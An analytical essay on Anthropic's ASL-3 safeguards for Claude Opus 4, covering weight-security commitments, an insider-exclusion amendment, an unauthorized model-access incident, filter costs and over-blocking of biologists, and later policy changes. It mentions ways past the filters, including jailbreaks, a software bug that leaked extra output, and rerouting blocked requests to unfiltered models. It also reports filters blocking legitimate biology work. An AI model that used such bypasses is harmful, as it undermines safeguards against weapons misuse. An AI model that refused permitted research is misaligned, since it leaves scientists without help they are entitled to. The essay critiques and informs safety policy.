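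The Security Standard calls for checks of both the design of the controls and their daily operation, along with attacks by expert testers, but it requires only that Anthropic "develop plans" for these audits. The company could therefore activate ASL-3 before an outsider had tested the finished system, though it said that it used simulated attacks to find weaknesses. Its list of remaining work began with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some people or systems were still exempt from some of the controls on the day of the release.

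### The amendment of 14 May

Until 14 May 2025, the Security Standard covered theft by all employees except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It therefore covered theft by an engineer who had access to the weights and wanted money. In version 2.1 of the policy, Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk".

Version 2.2 excluded that engineer. It divided insiders by access instead of skill. A "basic" insider has no access to systems that process model weights, while a "sophisticated" one has lasting access or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised protection only against basic insiders. The same document still described the standard as protection against "non-state attackers", although an employee acting alone is one.

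Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research critic who had doubted the decision on Sonnet 4, objected that nobody outside the company could tell how many people this excluded. Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" meant. Greenblatt thought the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical employees if the phrase included every system on which staff can do more with a model than query it through a secure interface. The words "can request" expand the group further by including people who have never had access but are eligible to ask for it.

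Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could stop organised criminals without stopping its own staff, because hackers typically take over an employee's account and use that person's access. Two-party approval is the best defence against this, and it still applies to the employees the amendment excludes. Anthropic had narrowed its commitment, but there is no sign that it removed any controls. Greenblatt's other worry was that employees would find it harder to hold the company accountable. Those who know security can judge it by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves, but once the standard excludes them, the answer no longer tells them whether Anthropic is meeting it.

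Anthropic gave its justification in the policy's changelog. The danger at the CBRN-3 threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk.

The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, since stealing weights is a serious crime that requires skill and access. The argument about numbers is weaker, because one thief is enough if they publish or sell the weights. Greenblatt similarly warned that someone might steal a model for its commercial value and that it could then spread widely.

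Even so, he was somewhat sympathetic to the view that weight security mattered less for CBRN-3. He guessed that current models with no safeguards would cause around 50,000 expected deaths a year, and he did not think a temporary gap in Opus 4's security mattered very much. He was more concerned that the same standard would later have to protect models that could speed up AI research, because competitors and hostile states would have much stronger reasons to steal them. Anthropic had already argued in the changelog that the main danger from such models was sabotage by the AI itself, which does not depend on theft.

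Anthropic relaxed the standard eight days before the release, although it had known for weeks or months that its next top model would have to meet it. The approaching release very probably prompted the change, which gives sceptics some evidence that Anthropic made the decision easier for itself.

Whether Anthropic broke its own rules depends partly on when it found that it could not rule out the dangerous capability, because that finding triggered the requirement for ASL-3 security. Its report on the new protections does not give the date. If the finding came before 14 May, the older, stricter wording applied, and Anthropic was in breach unless it met that wording or had temporary measures in place. Greenblatt accepted that it might have had such measures and found them too burdensome to keep. If the finding came after 14 May, only the new wording applied, but Anthropic would have made its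 decision about the model at most eight days before selling it.

A more innocent explanation fits the revision's date equally well. Anthropic was about to certify that it met the standard, so it may have read the footnotes closely and found a promise it no longer considered necessary. That would not explain why Anthropic called the revision minor without saying how many employees it affected.

### Do a cloud provider's staff count as insiders?

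Amazon and Google offer Claude from their data centres, in addition to Anthropic running it on its own systems, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it would offer Claude too. That day, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published a post there titled *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He argued that running Claude in other companies' data centres put Anthropic in breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

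His argument starts with Anthropic's promise to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams. He says copies of the weights are in many ordinary data centres that belong to three of the largest technology companies in the world. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's own team would have practically unlimited physical access to the machines and, if competent, could extract the weights without too much difficulty. Limits on outbound data would be little help because the team could take the information directly from the hardware.

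Habryka complained that Anthropic was not doing what it had promised, though he did not think its choice was especially reckless. He also suspected that Microsoft's weaker security might expose the weights to a wider range of attackers, but said he was not confident of this.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Habryka asked whether that held even if an executive at a cloud provider ordered the theft. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the amendment of 14 May addressed the concern. This second reply defends Anthropic on the ground that it never promised the weights would be safe from such an attack, whereas the first claimed that they were.

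Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on the policy, explained the second defence in more detail. He regarded people at partner companies as insiders, and noted that a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA seemed to support this. He was mainly concerned about individual terrorists and small groups, and did not think that theft by a cloud provider's executives would noticeably add to that risk.

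The text of the policy supports Habryka's reading. Corporate espionage teams and "internal employees" are separate items on the list of attackers, and the footnote that excludes sophisticated insiders is attached to "internal employees". Habryka said he had asked between five and 15 people, and that all of them found Karnofsky's reading unusual. He estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, whereas readers had expected 50 to 100. Anthropic's May 2025 report also lists protection against insider threats among the controls that partners must have, which suggests the company expected to defend the weights against some of its partners' staff.

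Karnofsky then narrowed his position, saying he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves and did not know why the policy referred to systems that process them. Under this reading, the standard covers a data-centre worker who can touch the machines but has no authorised access to the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but added that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details. He promised to argue for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

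The dispute then moved from wording to hardware. Another participant pointed out that Amazon's own operators cannot reach customers' data on its Nitro servers, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. He cited a paper by Anthropic on what data centres would need to do to protect a model even against physical tampering, and took it as a sign that current ones fell short. The Nitro evidence is good but covers only one provider, and a system that stops operators from logging in may not protect against people who take the machine apart.

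Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that one of the three providers had a capable espionage team, and about a 6% chance that one would consider an attempt to steal the weights worth the risk within a year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak thought the idea of a provider trying this was absurd, because the theft would probably be a felony and would permanently damage the company. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests though they had less to gain.

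Habryka also sketched a case in which the theft might be profitable. In his example, 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing the weights makes that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3% of the company's value, so the theft is profitable only if getting caught would cost less than 30% of that value. Prison sentences and the loss of every cloud customer who no longer trusted Microsoft could easily cost more than that, so Hodak's argument is stronger on this point, even with Habryka's illustrative numbers. But a promise to withstand corporate spies also covers spies who have no good reason to attack.

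### Incidents and outside checks since the release

No theft of Claude's weights appears to have become public since May 2025. This is mildly reassuring at best, because a thief who wanted to use the model secretly would have good reason to hide the theft.

The closest known incident to weight theft involved unauthorized use of a model rather than copying of it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few members of a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos, a restricted model with strong hacking abilities, on the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. Fortune (2026) added that one of them worked for an outside contractor, which helped the group get in. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group guessed the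 model's web address and went through the contractor's environment. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

The intruders did not take the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. The incident is therefore not evidence that the controls on the weights failed. It shows that a partner's systems can be the weak point, as Habryka had argued about data centres, and that unauthorised use could continue well beyond the first day. Limits on outbound data work only if the company detects a thief much sooner than that.

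Mythos's abilities also suggest that the standard will become harder to meet. In 2025 Anthropic counted only about ten non-state groups that had state-level resources and could build new attacks on unknown flaws. As models make such attacks easier, ordinary criminal groups, which the standard does cover, may gain the same ability. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company report of the same name, finds that hacking ability drove more of the changes in that report, including changes to the appendix on weight security, than anything else did.

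Independent checks lag behind Anthropic's own reporting on weight security. Anthropic published short accounts of that security in its February 2026 risk report and in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, but a company's description of its own controls cannot show that they work. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. It did not request one for the August report, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that in the trustees' place he would at least request one next time.

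Such a review can be unfavorable to the company. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), reviewers who had seen non-public material concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. That review did not cover theft of the weights, but the same arrangement would work for reviewing security.

A reviewer with access to Anthropic's records could settle the dispute about 14 May fairly quickly. The records should show when the company decided that it could not rule out the dangerous capability, which controls were running that day, and how many employees had access to the relevant systems or could request it. If the decision came before the amendment, and Anthropic had neither met the old wording nor put stopgaps in place, it broke the policy. The policy already required an outside review, roughly once a year,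 of whether the company had followed its own procedures, and that review could have covered this question.

It would take an experiment to find out how strong the protection is. Anthropic could give expert testers control of an ordinary employee's laptop and ask them to copy out a harmless file the size of the weights, then repeat the test with a two-party approver who has been deceived. The providers would have to agree to a similar test on the machines in their data centres, since that is the only way to answer Habryka's objection. If the testers got the whole file out, Anthropic could not reasonably call itself highly protected against criminal groups. If they failed every time, outsiders would have much better reason to trust the present controls, but they still could not assume that the preliminary controls of May 2025 had been as good.

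## What the protections cost users and Anthropic

The controls on the model weights mainly burdened Anthropic's own staff. The filters on Opus 4 also affected customers. They added computation to every answer and sometimes blocked legitimate requests, which was a particular problem for biologists because their ordinary work can resemble what Anthropic wanted to stop. Anthropic also needed engineers and security staff to keep the system running.

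Sharma and colleagues found that, for the same resistance to jailbreaks, larger filters generally block fewer harmless chemistry questions but need more computing. A company can therefore save money by using a smaller filter that blocks more of scientists' harmless questions, or spend engineering time on reducing both the computing needed and the number of harmless questions blocked.

### Wrongly blocked requests

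The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical as a product. With better methods, Sharma and colleagues cut the false-positive rate to about 1.74% for filters covering CBRN topics. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations.

Neither figure describes Opus 4, whose filters covered biological weapons and had a lower target for false positives. In its report on the new protections, Anthropic called false positives "inevitable" and expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. The launch documents contain no false-positive rate for Opus 4 with its filters on.

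A later statement permits a rough estimate. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic said it had reduced false positives tenfold since it "originally described" the filters, and twofold since Opus 4. If r is the original rate, then

rate for Opus 4 = 2 × r ÷ 10 = r ÷ 5

Anthropic did not say which starting rate it used. If it meant 0.38%, the filters on Opus 4 wrongly blocked about 0.08% of conversations, or one in 1,300. If it meant 1.74%, they wrongly blocked about 0.35%, or one in 290. Starting from the prototype's 44% would give nearly 9%, which is hard to reconcile with a "narrow range of traffic".

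| System | Legitimate requests blocked | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN prototype | About 44% of all traffic refused | Higher than for the later research filters |
| Improved CBRN research filters, January 2025 | About 1.74% | No separate figure |
| Chemical-weapons research filters, January 2025 | 0.38 points more refusals | 23.7% on top of running the model |
| Opus 4, May 2025 | No figure; perhaps 0.08% to 0.35% | "Moderate" |
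| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Half the rate for Opus 4 | No figure |
| Redesigned filters, January 2026 | At most 0.05% | About 3.5% of the previous generation's |

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the figure in the last row, which comes from running the redesigned filters on real traffic without blocking anything. The filters flagged 0.05% of the traffic. Some of those flags may have been correct, so flagged legitimate requests made up at most 0.05% of the traffic.

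### How a small error rate falls on a few people

An average over all traffic mostly reflects people who never mention biology. Early research had already shown that wrongful blocks are concentrated among people who ask technical questions. When Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons filters on harmless exam questions, the filters blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. The researchers thought small filters lacked the expertise to classify difficult technical content.

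Biology had the same problem, and retraining the filter made it worse. When Anthropic tested its method for quickly retraining a filter against new jailbreaks, one round raised the share of GPQA biology questions it blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic suspected that the retrained filter was blocking more general biology, and thought that training it on more harmless examples of advanced biology would probably help.

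The burden on any group of users follows from a simple formula:

group's rate = overall rate × group's share of wrongful blocks ÷ group's share of traffic

A company can truthfully report a negligible error rate for its filters while one profession finds the product close to unusable. Suppose the filters wrongly block 0.05% of a million conversations, or 500. Suppose also that virologists and researchers in neighbouring fields hold 1,000 of the million conversations but account for 400 of the wrongful blocks. With these invented shares, the researchers would lose 40% of their conversations, and everyone else would lose 100 out of 999,000, or about one in 10,000.

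A single virologist's working day looks worse still, because research involves a series of connected questions. If a filter blocks 17.9% of technical questions, and each block is independent of the others, the chance of at least one block in five questions is

1 − 0.821^5 ≈ 63%

At 21.5%, the chance is about 70%. These figures may be too high for most biologists, whose daily questions are easier than GPQA's. They may be too low for virologists, since the filters blocked 72.3% of SecureBio's virology test just before the release. Anthropic reported this as evidence of good coverage, but a virologist investigating a failed experiment would want a much lower figure.

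False-positive rates leave out some legitimate requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose because the research requires the same knowledge as a weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an Anthropic post about a much newer model, gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to prevent. The post uses "false positives" for very low-risk requests that the filter stops anyway, and treats professional work with possible harmful uses as a separate category that Anthropic intends to block, though a vaccine researcher gets no answer in either case.

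### Computing

The filters are language models, so running them costs money each time someone uses Claude. The research filters from January 2025 added 23.7% to the cost of running the model they protected. For Opus 4, Anthropic reported "only moderate compute overhead" in testing before the release but gave no number. Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the overhead was about 1%.

The research figure of 23.7% probably overstates the overhead for Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues used small Haiku models to guard a mid-sized Sonnet model, while Opus 4 was larger and cost customers five times as much as Sonnet 4. If Opus 4 was also five times as expensive to run, the same filters would have added about 4.7% (23.7 ÷ 5). Prices are only a rough guide to running costs, but Anthropic also used smaller filters in production, which would have lowered the figure further. Mowshowitz's guess is therefore plausible,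 and an overhead above 5% would be surprising.

The only production figure comes from Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2026 that in some models the filters made up "close to 5% of total inference costs" (the cost of running a model to answer users) and that this cut into Anthropic's profit margins. His figure is a share of the total, whereas the research figure is an addition to the cost of the model alone. Measured his way, the research filters would have taken up about 19% of the total, so the filters' share had fallen by roughly three-quarters even for the models he meant. Those were probably the cheaper ones, because the same filter is a larger part of a smaller bill. Extending the filters to Sonnet 4 would have been relatively expensive for the same reason.

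*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a redesign that reduced the filters' compute use much further, although the first change increased it. To catch disguised answers, the researchers replaced the separate input and output filters with one filter that reads each answer together with the question. This used about 50% more compute than the previous generation. They then added a smaller filter in front of it to check all traffic and pass on only the suspicious part, about 10%. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut compute use by a factor of 5.4.

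Finally, they added linear probes, which are simple calculations on the numbers that Claude produces internally as it writes. Because Claude has to produce these numbers anyway, the probes need almost no extra computing. They reduced the cost by another factor of eight. Relative to the previous generation, the result is

1.5 ÷ 5.4 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.035, or 3.5%

If the original overhead of 23.7% fell in the same proportion, the new overhead would be about 0.8%. This is approximate because the previous generation in this comparison was not identical to the January 2025 filters.

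Anthropic's researchers have also changed how they describe the older system's refusals and overhead. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues wrote that the filters were viable for deployment with an extra 0.38 percentage points of refusals and a 23.7% overhead. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which shares several researchers with the earlier paper, said the same refusal rate and overhead had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Researchers presenting an improvement have a reason to stress the faults of earlier work, but the later description is more believable because few businesses would want to add almost a quarter to the cost of their main product.

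### Biologists and their ways around the filters

Anthropic wanted biologists as customers. In September 2025 it gave two examples of the good that AI could do in biology. Benchling used Claude to help researchers structure data, and Biomni used it to speed up bioinformatics. Anthropic described the protections on Opus 4 as "narrowly focused".

Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption from certain actions of the filters. Anthropic vetted each applicant by hand, checking that it was genuine, had basic security and had followed the usage policy. Anthropic continued to monitor how approved customers used the model and could turn the filters back on if it suspected misuse.

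The exemption scheme suited established companies and large institutions much better than students, independent researchers or new laboratories, because Anthropic offered it to organisations with which it already had a relationship. There was a security reason to be strict, since an attacker who steals an exempt customer's login does not need a jailbreak, so every exemption creates another account to protect. Anthropic has not published how many organisations applied, how many it approved or how long they waited.

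Everyone else could use Sonnet 4, which had no such filters. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 with filters, it showed developers how to make their software detect a block, send the request to Sonnet 4 automatically and log possible false positives. Developers could also report mistaken blocks to Anthropic's support team. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, Anthropic's help page for app users, says the filters may sometimes flag normal content.

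Users who switched to Sonnet 4 lost little on simple questions, but researchers lost more on difficult biology, because Sonnet 4 was clearly weaker than Opus 4 at designing laboratory workflows.

Switching to another company's model became less useful over time. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. OpenAI offers less restricted access only to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, so a scientist without a large employer could face much the same obstacle at both companies.

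Scientists' prominent complaints date from 2026 and concern Claude Fable 5, not Opus 4. The lack of a public outcry in 2025 suggests that Opus 4's filters troubled few people, though some may have quietly switched models. Anthropic blocked far more with Fable 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on 9 June that Anthropic would send certain queries, including some on biology and cybersecurity, to the older Opus 4.8. AI researchers were angry when they learned of this, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

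An anonymous biologist made the most detailed complaint in a guest post for Cremieux that June, *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist wrote that the safeguards kept even the simplest biology questions, including those about personal health and undergraduate coursework, from reaching Fable 5. The biologist also objected that outsiders cannot inspect the tests Anthropic uses to justify such restrictions, and instead examined a bioinformatics benchmark Anthropic had released. The post reported several errors in it, such as a question about a "human organ" based on what were clearly mouse genes.

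Those errors are weak evidence about Anthropic's weapons-related tests, which different people may have written and checked. The biologist also admitted not checking every question thoroughly. But the complaint about secrecy also applies to Opus 4. A scientist who loses part of a working day to a filter has to trust that the danger justifies the loss.

Anthropic largely conceded that it blocked too much. In August 2026 it wrote that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Blocking the whole subject let Anthropic sell the model to everyone else sooner, but it hurt biologists most.

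In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model after the company rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that everyday questions, such as how to interpret laboratory results, would now get through far more often. Fable 5 still sent requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their work.

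By then Anthropic had a more formal route for these users, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers life science professionals other Claude models with looser biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers can apply through the program for more advanced capabilities. The company was also still trying to attract scientists, and its *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for them that August. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to regret blocking their questions.

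### Work inside the company

Anthropic has published less about what ASL-3 required in staff and employees' time than about any other cost of the protections. It counted 5.2% of its employees in security and related jobs, but that share overstates the additional staff, because Anthropic would have needed many of them under ASL-2 as well, to protect customers' data and its own business. It has given no figure for the additional staff or for the time other employees lose to precautions such as two-party approval.

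The payments to outside testers were small. Sharma and colleagues paid out $95,000 in the first invited programme, which took thousands of hours of testers' time. Most of the expense was probably engineers' salaries, because a good filter can still fail if the software around it is faulty. In that same programme, one tester's apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a software mistake that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter detected harmful content.

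After launch, Anthropic still has to check that each retrained filter does not block too much legitimate biology. Reducing the blocks on Fable 5 took several weeks and required advice from experts inside and outside the company.

### Whether the cost was low enough

Activating the protections in May 2025 probably put little burden on Anthropic. The filters are unlikely to have added more than 5% to the cost of running Opus 4. They rarely affected customers outside biology, and those affected could use Sonnet 4 instead. Anthropic had already done most of the engineering. This small burden fits the easy-call explanation well.

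The cost may not have been trivial. The break-even calculation for the safeguards assumed a cost of $100 million a year. The filters alone, at 5% of total inference costs, would reach that figure once Anthropic was spending $2 billion a year to run the protected models. The calculation was also meant to include costs to users, but nobody has estimated how much research the filters delayed. If the burden on virologists was anything like the 40% in the example, a decision that was easy for Anthropic seriously hampered their work.

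The low cost to Anthropic does not show why it acted, because a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe and one that mainly wanted good publicity would both try to minimize the cost of the protections. The cost figures can weaken only the claim that Anthropic made a large sacrifice when it released Opus 4. They are also consistent with Jared Kaplan's hope of showing other companies that they could adopt such protections without an economic loss.

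Better data could show how much the protections burdened users and Anthropic. Anthropic would need to publish the share of Opus 4 conversations that the filters stopped each month after launch, and have independent biologists review a sample to estimate how many were legitimate. The reviewers should count legitimate research that Anthropic blocked on purpose separately from conversations blocked by mistake. The figures would have to separate professional biologists from other users, because an overall average would hide how often the filters blocked biologists. Anthropic would also need to publish the filters' share of the cost of running Opus 4, the number of exemption requests it refused, and the number of customers who reduced their spending after a block.

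The protections did little harm to users or Anthropic if the filters stopped fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate conversations overall and fewer than one in 50 among biologists, added 1% or 2% to running costs, and drove away almost no customers. Anthropic gave up more than its critics assume if the filters stopped a third of virologists' legitimate conversations and laboratories moved their work elsewhere. The company should already have much of this information. It wrote in May 2025 that its monitoring allowed it to identify the rate of false positives, which it could publish without revealing how to get past the filters.

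## What became of the protections after Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic called the protections on Opus 4 provisional and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if further testing showed that it did not need them. Anthropic appears never to have moved it back or published a final finding on whether it had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. Within a few months the stricter safeguards had become the company's usual ones.

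### No verdict on Opus 4

The closest thing to an update came in August 2025 with Opus 4.1, a slightly improved version of the model. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) places Opus 4.1 under ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure", like Opus 4 before it. Three months after Opus 4's release, Anthropic was still not claiming to have found that either model required ASL-3.

The August tests of Opus 4.1 could not have changed that. The model was too small an advance for the policy to require a full assessment. Anthropic voluntarily ran some automated tests, but no human-participant trials or expert red-teaming. Since the model already had ASL-3 protections, Anthropic focused on showing that it did not need ASL-4.

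Anthropic did correct its results for one Opus 4 test, on evading DNA screening, after publishing wrong scores for two of the five criteria in May. The corrected results show both models reliably meeting two of the five criteria but still falling far short on at least one of the others. The test remained mildly reassuring.

By November 2025 Anthropic had largely stopped investigating whether models like Opus 4 were dangerous enough to need ASL-3 protections. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists no trial with novices among its ASL-3 tests. The human trial it lists measured help to experts and was a test for ASL-4. Without another planning trial, Anthropic was unlikely to show that Opus 4 needed the protections or to rule that out.

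Opus 4 still had its ASL-3 protections in February 2026. In a risk report that month, Anthropic named Sonnet 4 as its most capable model with only ASL-2 protections, which would have been false if the more capable Opus 4 had been moved down to ASL-2. Anthropic also explained that month why such verdicts were hard to reach. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but found that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

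Anthropic had not promised to publish a final answer on whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and few customers had a reason to want one once Opus 4.1 was on sale. But Zvi Mowshowitz had defended the decision partly by predicting that Anthropic would probably find ASL-3 unnecessary and step back. Anthropic never completed the tests that might have justified stepping back, so it never showed that it would.

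### How the exception became the rule

| Model | Release | Protections | Stated reason or main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | ASL-3 | Precaution, as for Opus 4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | ASL-3 | Scored 0.89 and 0.88 on the long virology tasks |
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | ASL-2 | No better than Sonnet 4 on most relevant tests |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | ASL-3 | The model's "demonstrated capabilities" |
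| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | ASL-3 | High levels of biology and chemistry knowledge |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | ASL-3 measures with more robust filters | Probably past the threshold for known weapons |
| Fable 5 and the later Mythos models | From June 2026 | ASL-3 measures or stronger, with much wider biology filters at first | A general promise in the policy, covering any model with the capability |

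Anthropic extended ASL-3 beyond its most expensive line of models with Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. After that, customers who wanted to avoid the filters had to choose an older or smaller model. Haiku 4.5 was the only later release in the table to stay below ASL-3.

Anthropic's reasons for the protections became firmer over the same period. It had applied them to Opus 4 because it could not rule out the danger, and six months later it applied them to Opus 4.5 because of what the model had shown it could do. In giving that reason, Anthropic did not quite say that Opus 4.5 had crossed CBRN-3. In February 2026 it still wrote of "substantial uncertainty" about whether its models had definitively passed such thresholds.

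Claude Mythos Preview, which came eleven months after Opus 4, was the first model Anthropic placed above the threshold for helping people make known weapons. Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed it, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the model's system card. The model could give specific, usable information that might save even experts a good deal of time.

The automated tests hardly explain this change of view. On the first long virology task, Opus 4 scored 0.84 in the August 2025 figures and Opus 4.5 scored 0.845. Mythos Preview's two scores were 0.81 and 0.94. If these are in the usual order, with the first task first, Mythos Preview, which had probably crossed the threshold, did slightly worse on that task than the model Anthropic could not classify. Scores on the second task rose from 0.72 for Opus 4 to 0.912 for Opus 4.5. But all three models were above the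 80% rule-in mark on the first task, which could no longer distinguish between them. The firmer judgement must therefore have depended mostly on experts' impressions and on other tests.

Anthropic did not always read these scores carefully either. It wrote in the Opus 4.5 card that the model had beaten Sonnet 4.5 on both virology tasks, but by its own figures Opus 4.5 scored lower on the first, 0.845 against 0.89. The mistake did not affect whether the model needed protection, since both scores were well inside the range that called for it.

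### Whether "cannot rule out" applied to the next threshold

Once every large model had ASL-3 protections, Anthropic still had to determine under the policy whether a model needed ASL-4. For biology, that depended on whether the model reached CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state weapons programmes. Version 2.2 of the policy was still in force when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, so the burden of proof was the same as for Opus 4.

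Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 did not cross the CBRN-4 threshold, but said this was "less clear" than it would have liked. In a trial with experts, the model was meaningfully more helpful than its predecessors. Participants scored much higher and made fewer critical errors, but the remaining errors still made their protocols unworkable. The model also exceeded the rule-out threshold on three of six computational biology tasks. On separate bioinformatics problems, it scored 0.737, compared with 0.623 for human experts who had tried only some of them.

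Another reason Anthropic gave for its doubts was that it did not know enough about how state weapons programmes work, partly because the information is restricted, to say which abilities would matter most. Later in the same card, however, it wrote that current models were "significantly far away" from the threshold. It is difficult to see how both statements could be right, because if Anthropic did not know where the threshold was, it could not be sure that its models were far from it.

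The evidence awkwardly resembles the evidence on Opus 4. In May 2025 the planning trial's result was below Anthropic's limit and every participant had made a critical error, but Anthropic decided it could not rule out CBRN-3. In November the experts' trial's result was below the rule-out threshold, critical errors remained, and Anthropic ruled out CBRN-4. Anthropic could fairly answer that CBRN-4 is much more demanding and that a different trial may have left a wider margin. But another difference is that the ASL-3 safeguards were ready in May, while nobody had defined the ASL-4 safeguards. If Anthropic had been unable to rule out CBRN-4, its policy would have required protections that did not yet exist.

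Anthropic handled a different threshold, AI R&D-4, more as it had handled Opus 4, taking precautions without first establishing that a model had crossed it. The threshold covers models that could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company had meant to rule this out with benchmark scores, but Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the cutoff, so it relied partly on a survey of 18 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job. It promised to write a report on sabotage risk for any later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not that model had crossed the threshold. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when it admitted that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

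That promise follows the same reasoning as the May 2025 decision, because Anthropic met the stricter requirement before knowing whether it applied. Anthropic could do so because it already had the necessary security standard and had written a similar report for Opus 4.

Anthropic again concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the higher biological threshold. Experts had found weaknesses such as a preference for complicated approaches over practical ones and trouble telling workable ideas from unworkable ones (*Section 2*). More than a dozen experts tested the model, and their median rating of its uplift was 2 out of 4. In a trial on virology protocols, people using it made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and none produced a complete protocol. These are better grounds than Anthropic gave for Opus 4.5 because they describe what the model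 did badly, not only how it compared with an earlier one.

According to the report Webull carried, Anthropic still did not say in August 2026 that its models could replace the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon. It rated the risk as low but stressed how uncertain that rating was.

### What version 3 of the policy changed

Anthropic rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3 separates what the company intends to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the current text, version 3.4, the two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons work like this:

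| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Takes the place of the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Anthropic's own plan | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses of the model; identify the most worrying routes and advise policymakers |
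| Recommendation to the industry | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous | The same against well-resourced groups, probably with weight security near SL4, the second-highest level on a scale by the research organisation RAND |

The first column is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. The second replaces CBRN-4. Anthropic no longer has to define ASL-4, because it found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue. It uses the label ASL-3 only for protections that already exist.

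Those protections still include real-time filters, vetting of the customers who are exempt from them, red-teaming, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and what Anthropic calls "a number of noteworthy security controls". The filters must be at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. That minimum dates from 2025, and an automated system can now get past such filters better than human testers can. Anthropic says it also expects to meet its recommendation to the industry, which would require the filters to keep up with attackers, but does not guarantee it.

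The wording on theft has become looser. Version 2.2 listed the attackers against whom Anthropic had to be highly protected, including organised criminals and corporate spies. Version 3.4 has no such list, and for known weapons it recommends only "precautions against opportunistic theft". Anthropic may be doing as much as before, since it has promised measures that are at least as robust, but outsiders have less specific wording to hold it to. The long argument about whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders is now mostly moot.

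A model that crossed the new threshold for novel weapons would need roughly the present protections over a wider range of subjects, not a new standard. Anthropic would therefore give up much less than under the old threshold by admitting that it could not rule the capability out. One could welcome this, since it makes an honest admission more likely. But Anthropic recommends considerably more to the industry than it promises to do alone, and the gap is largest for the most serious dangers.

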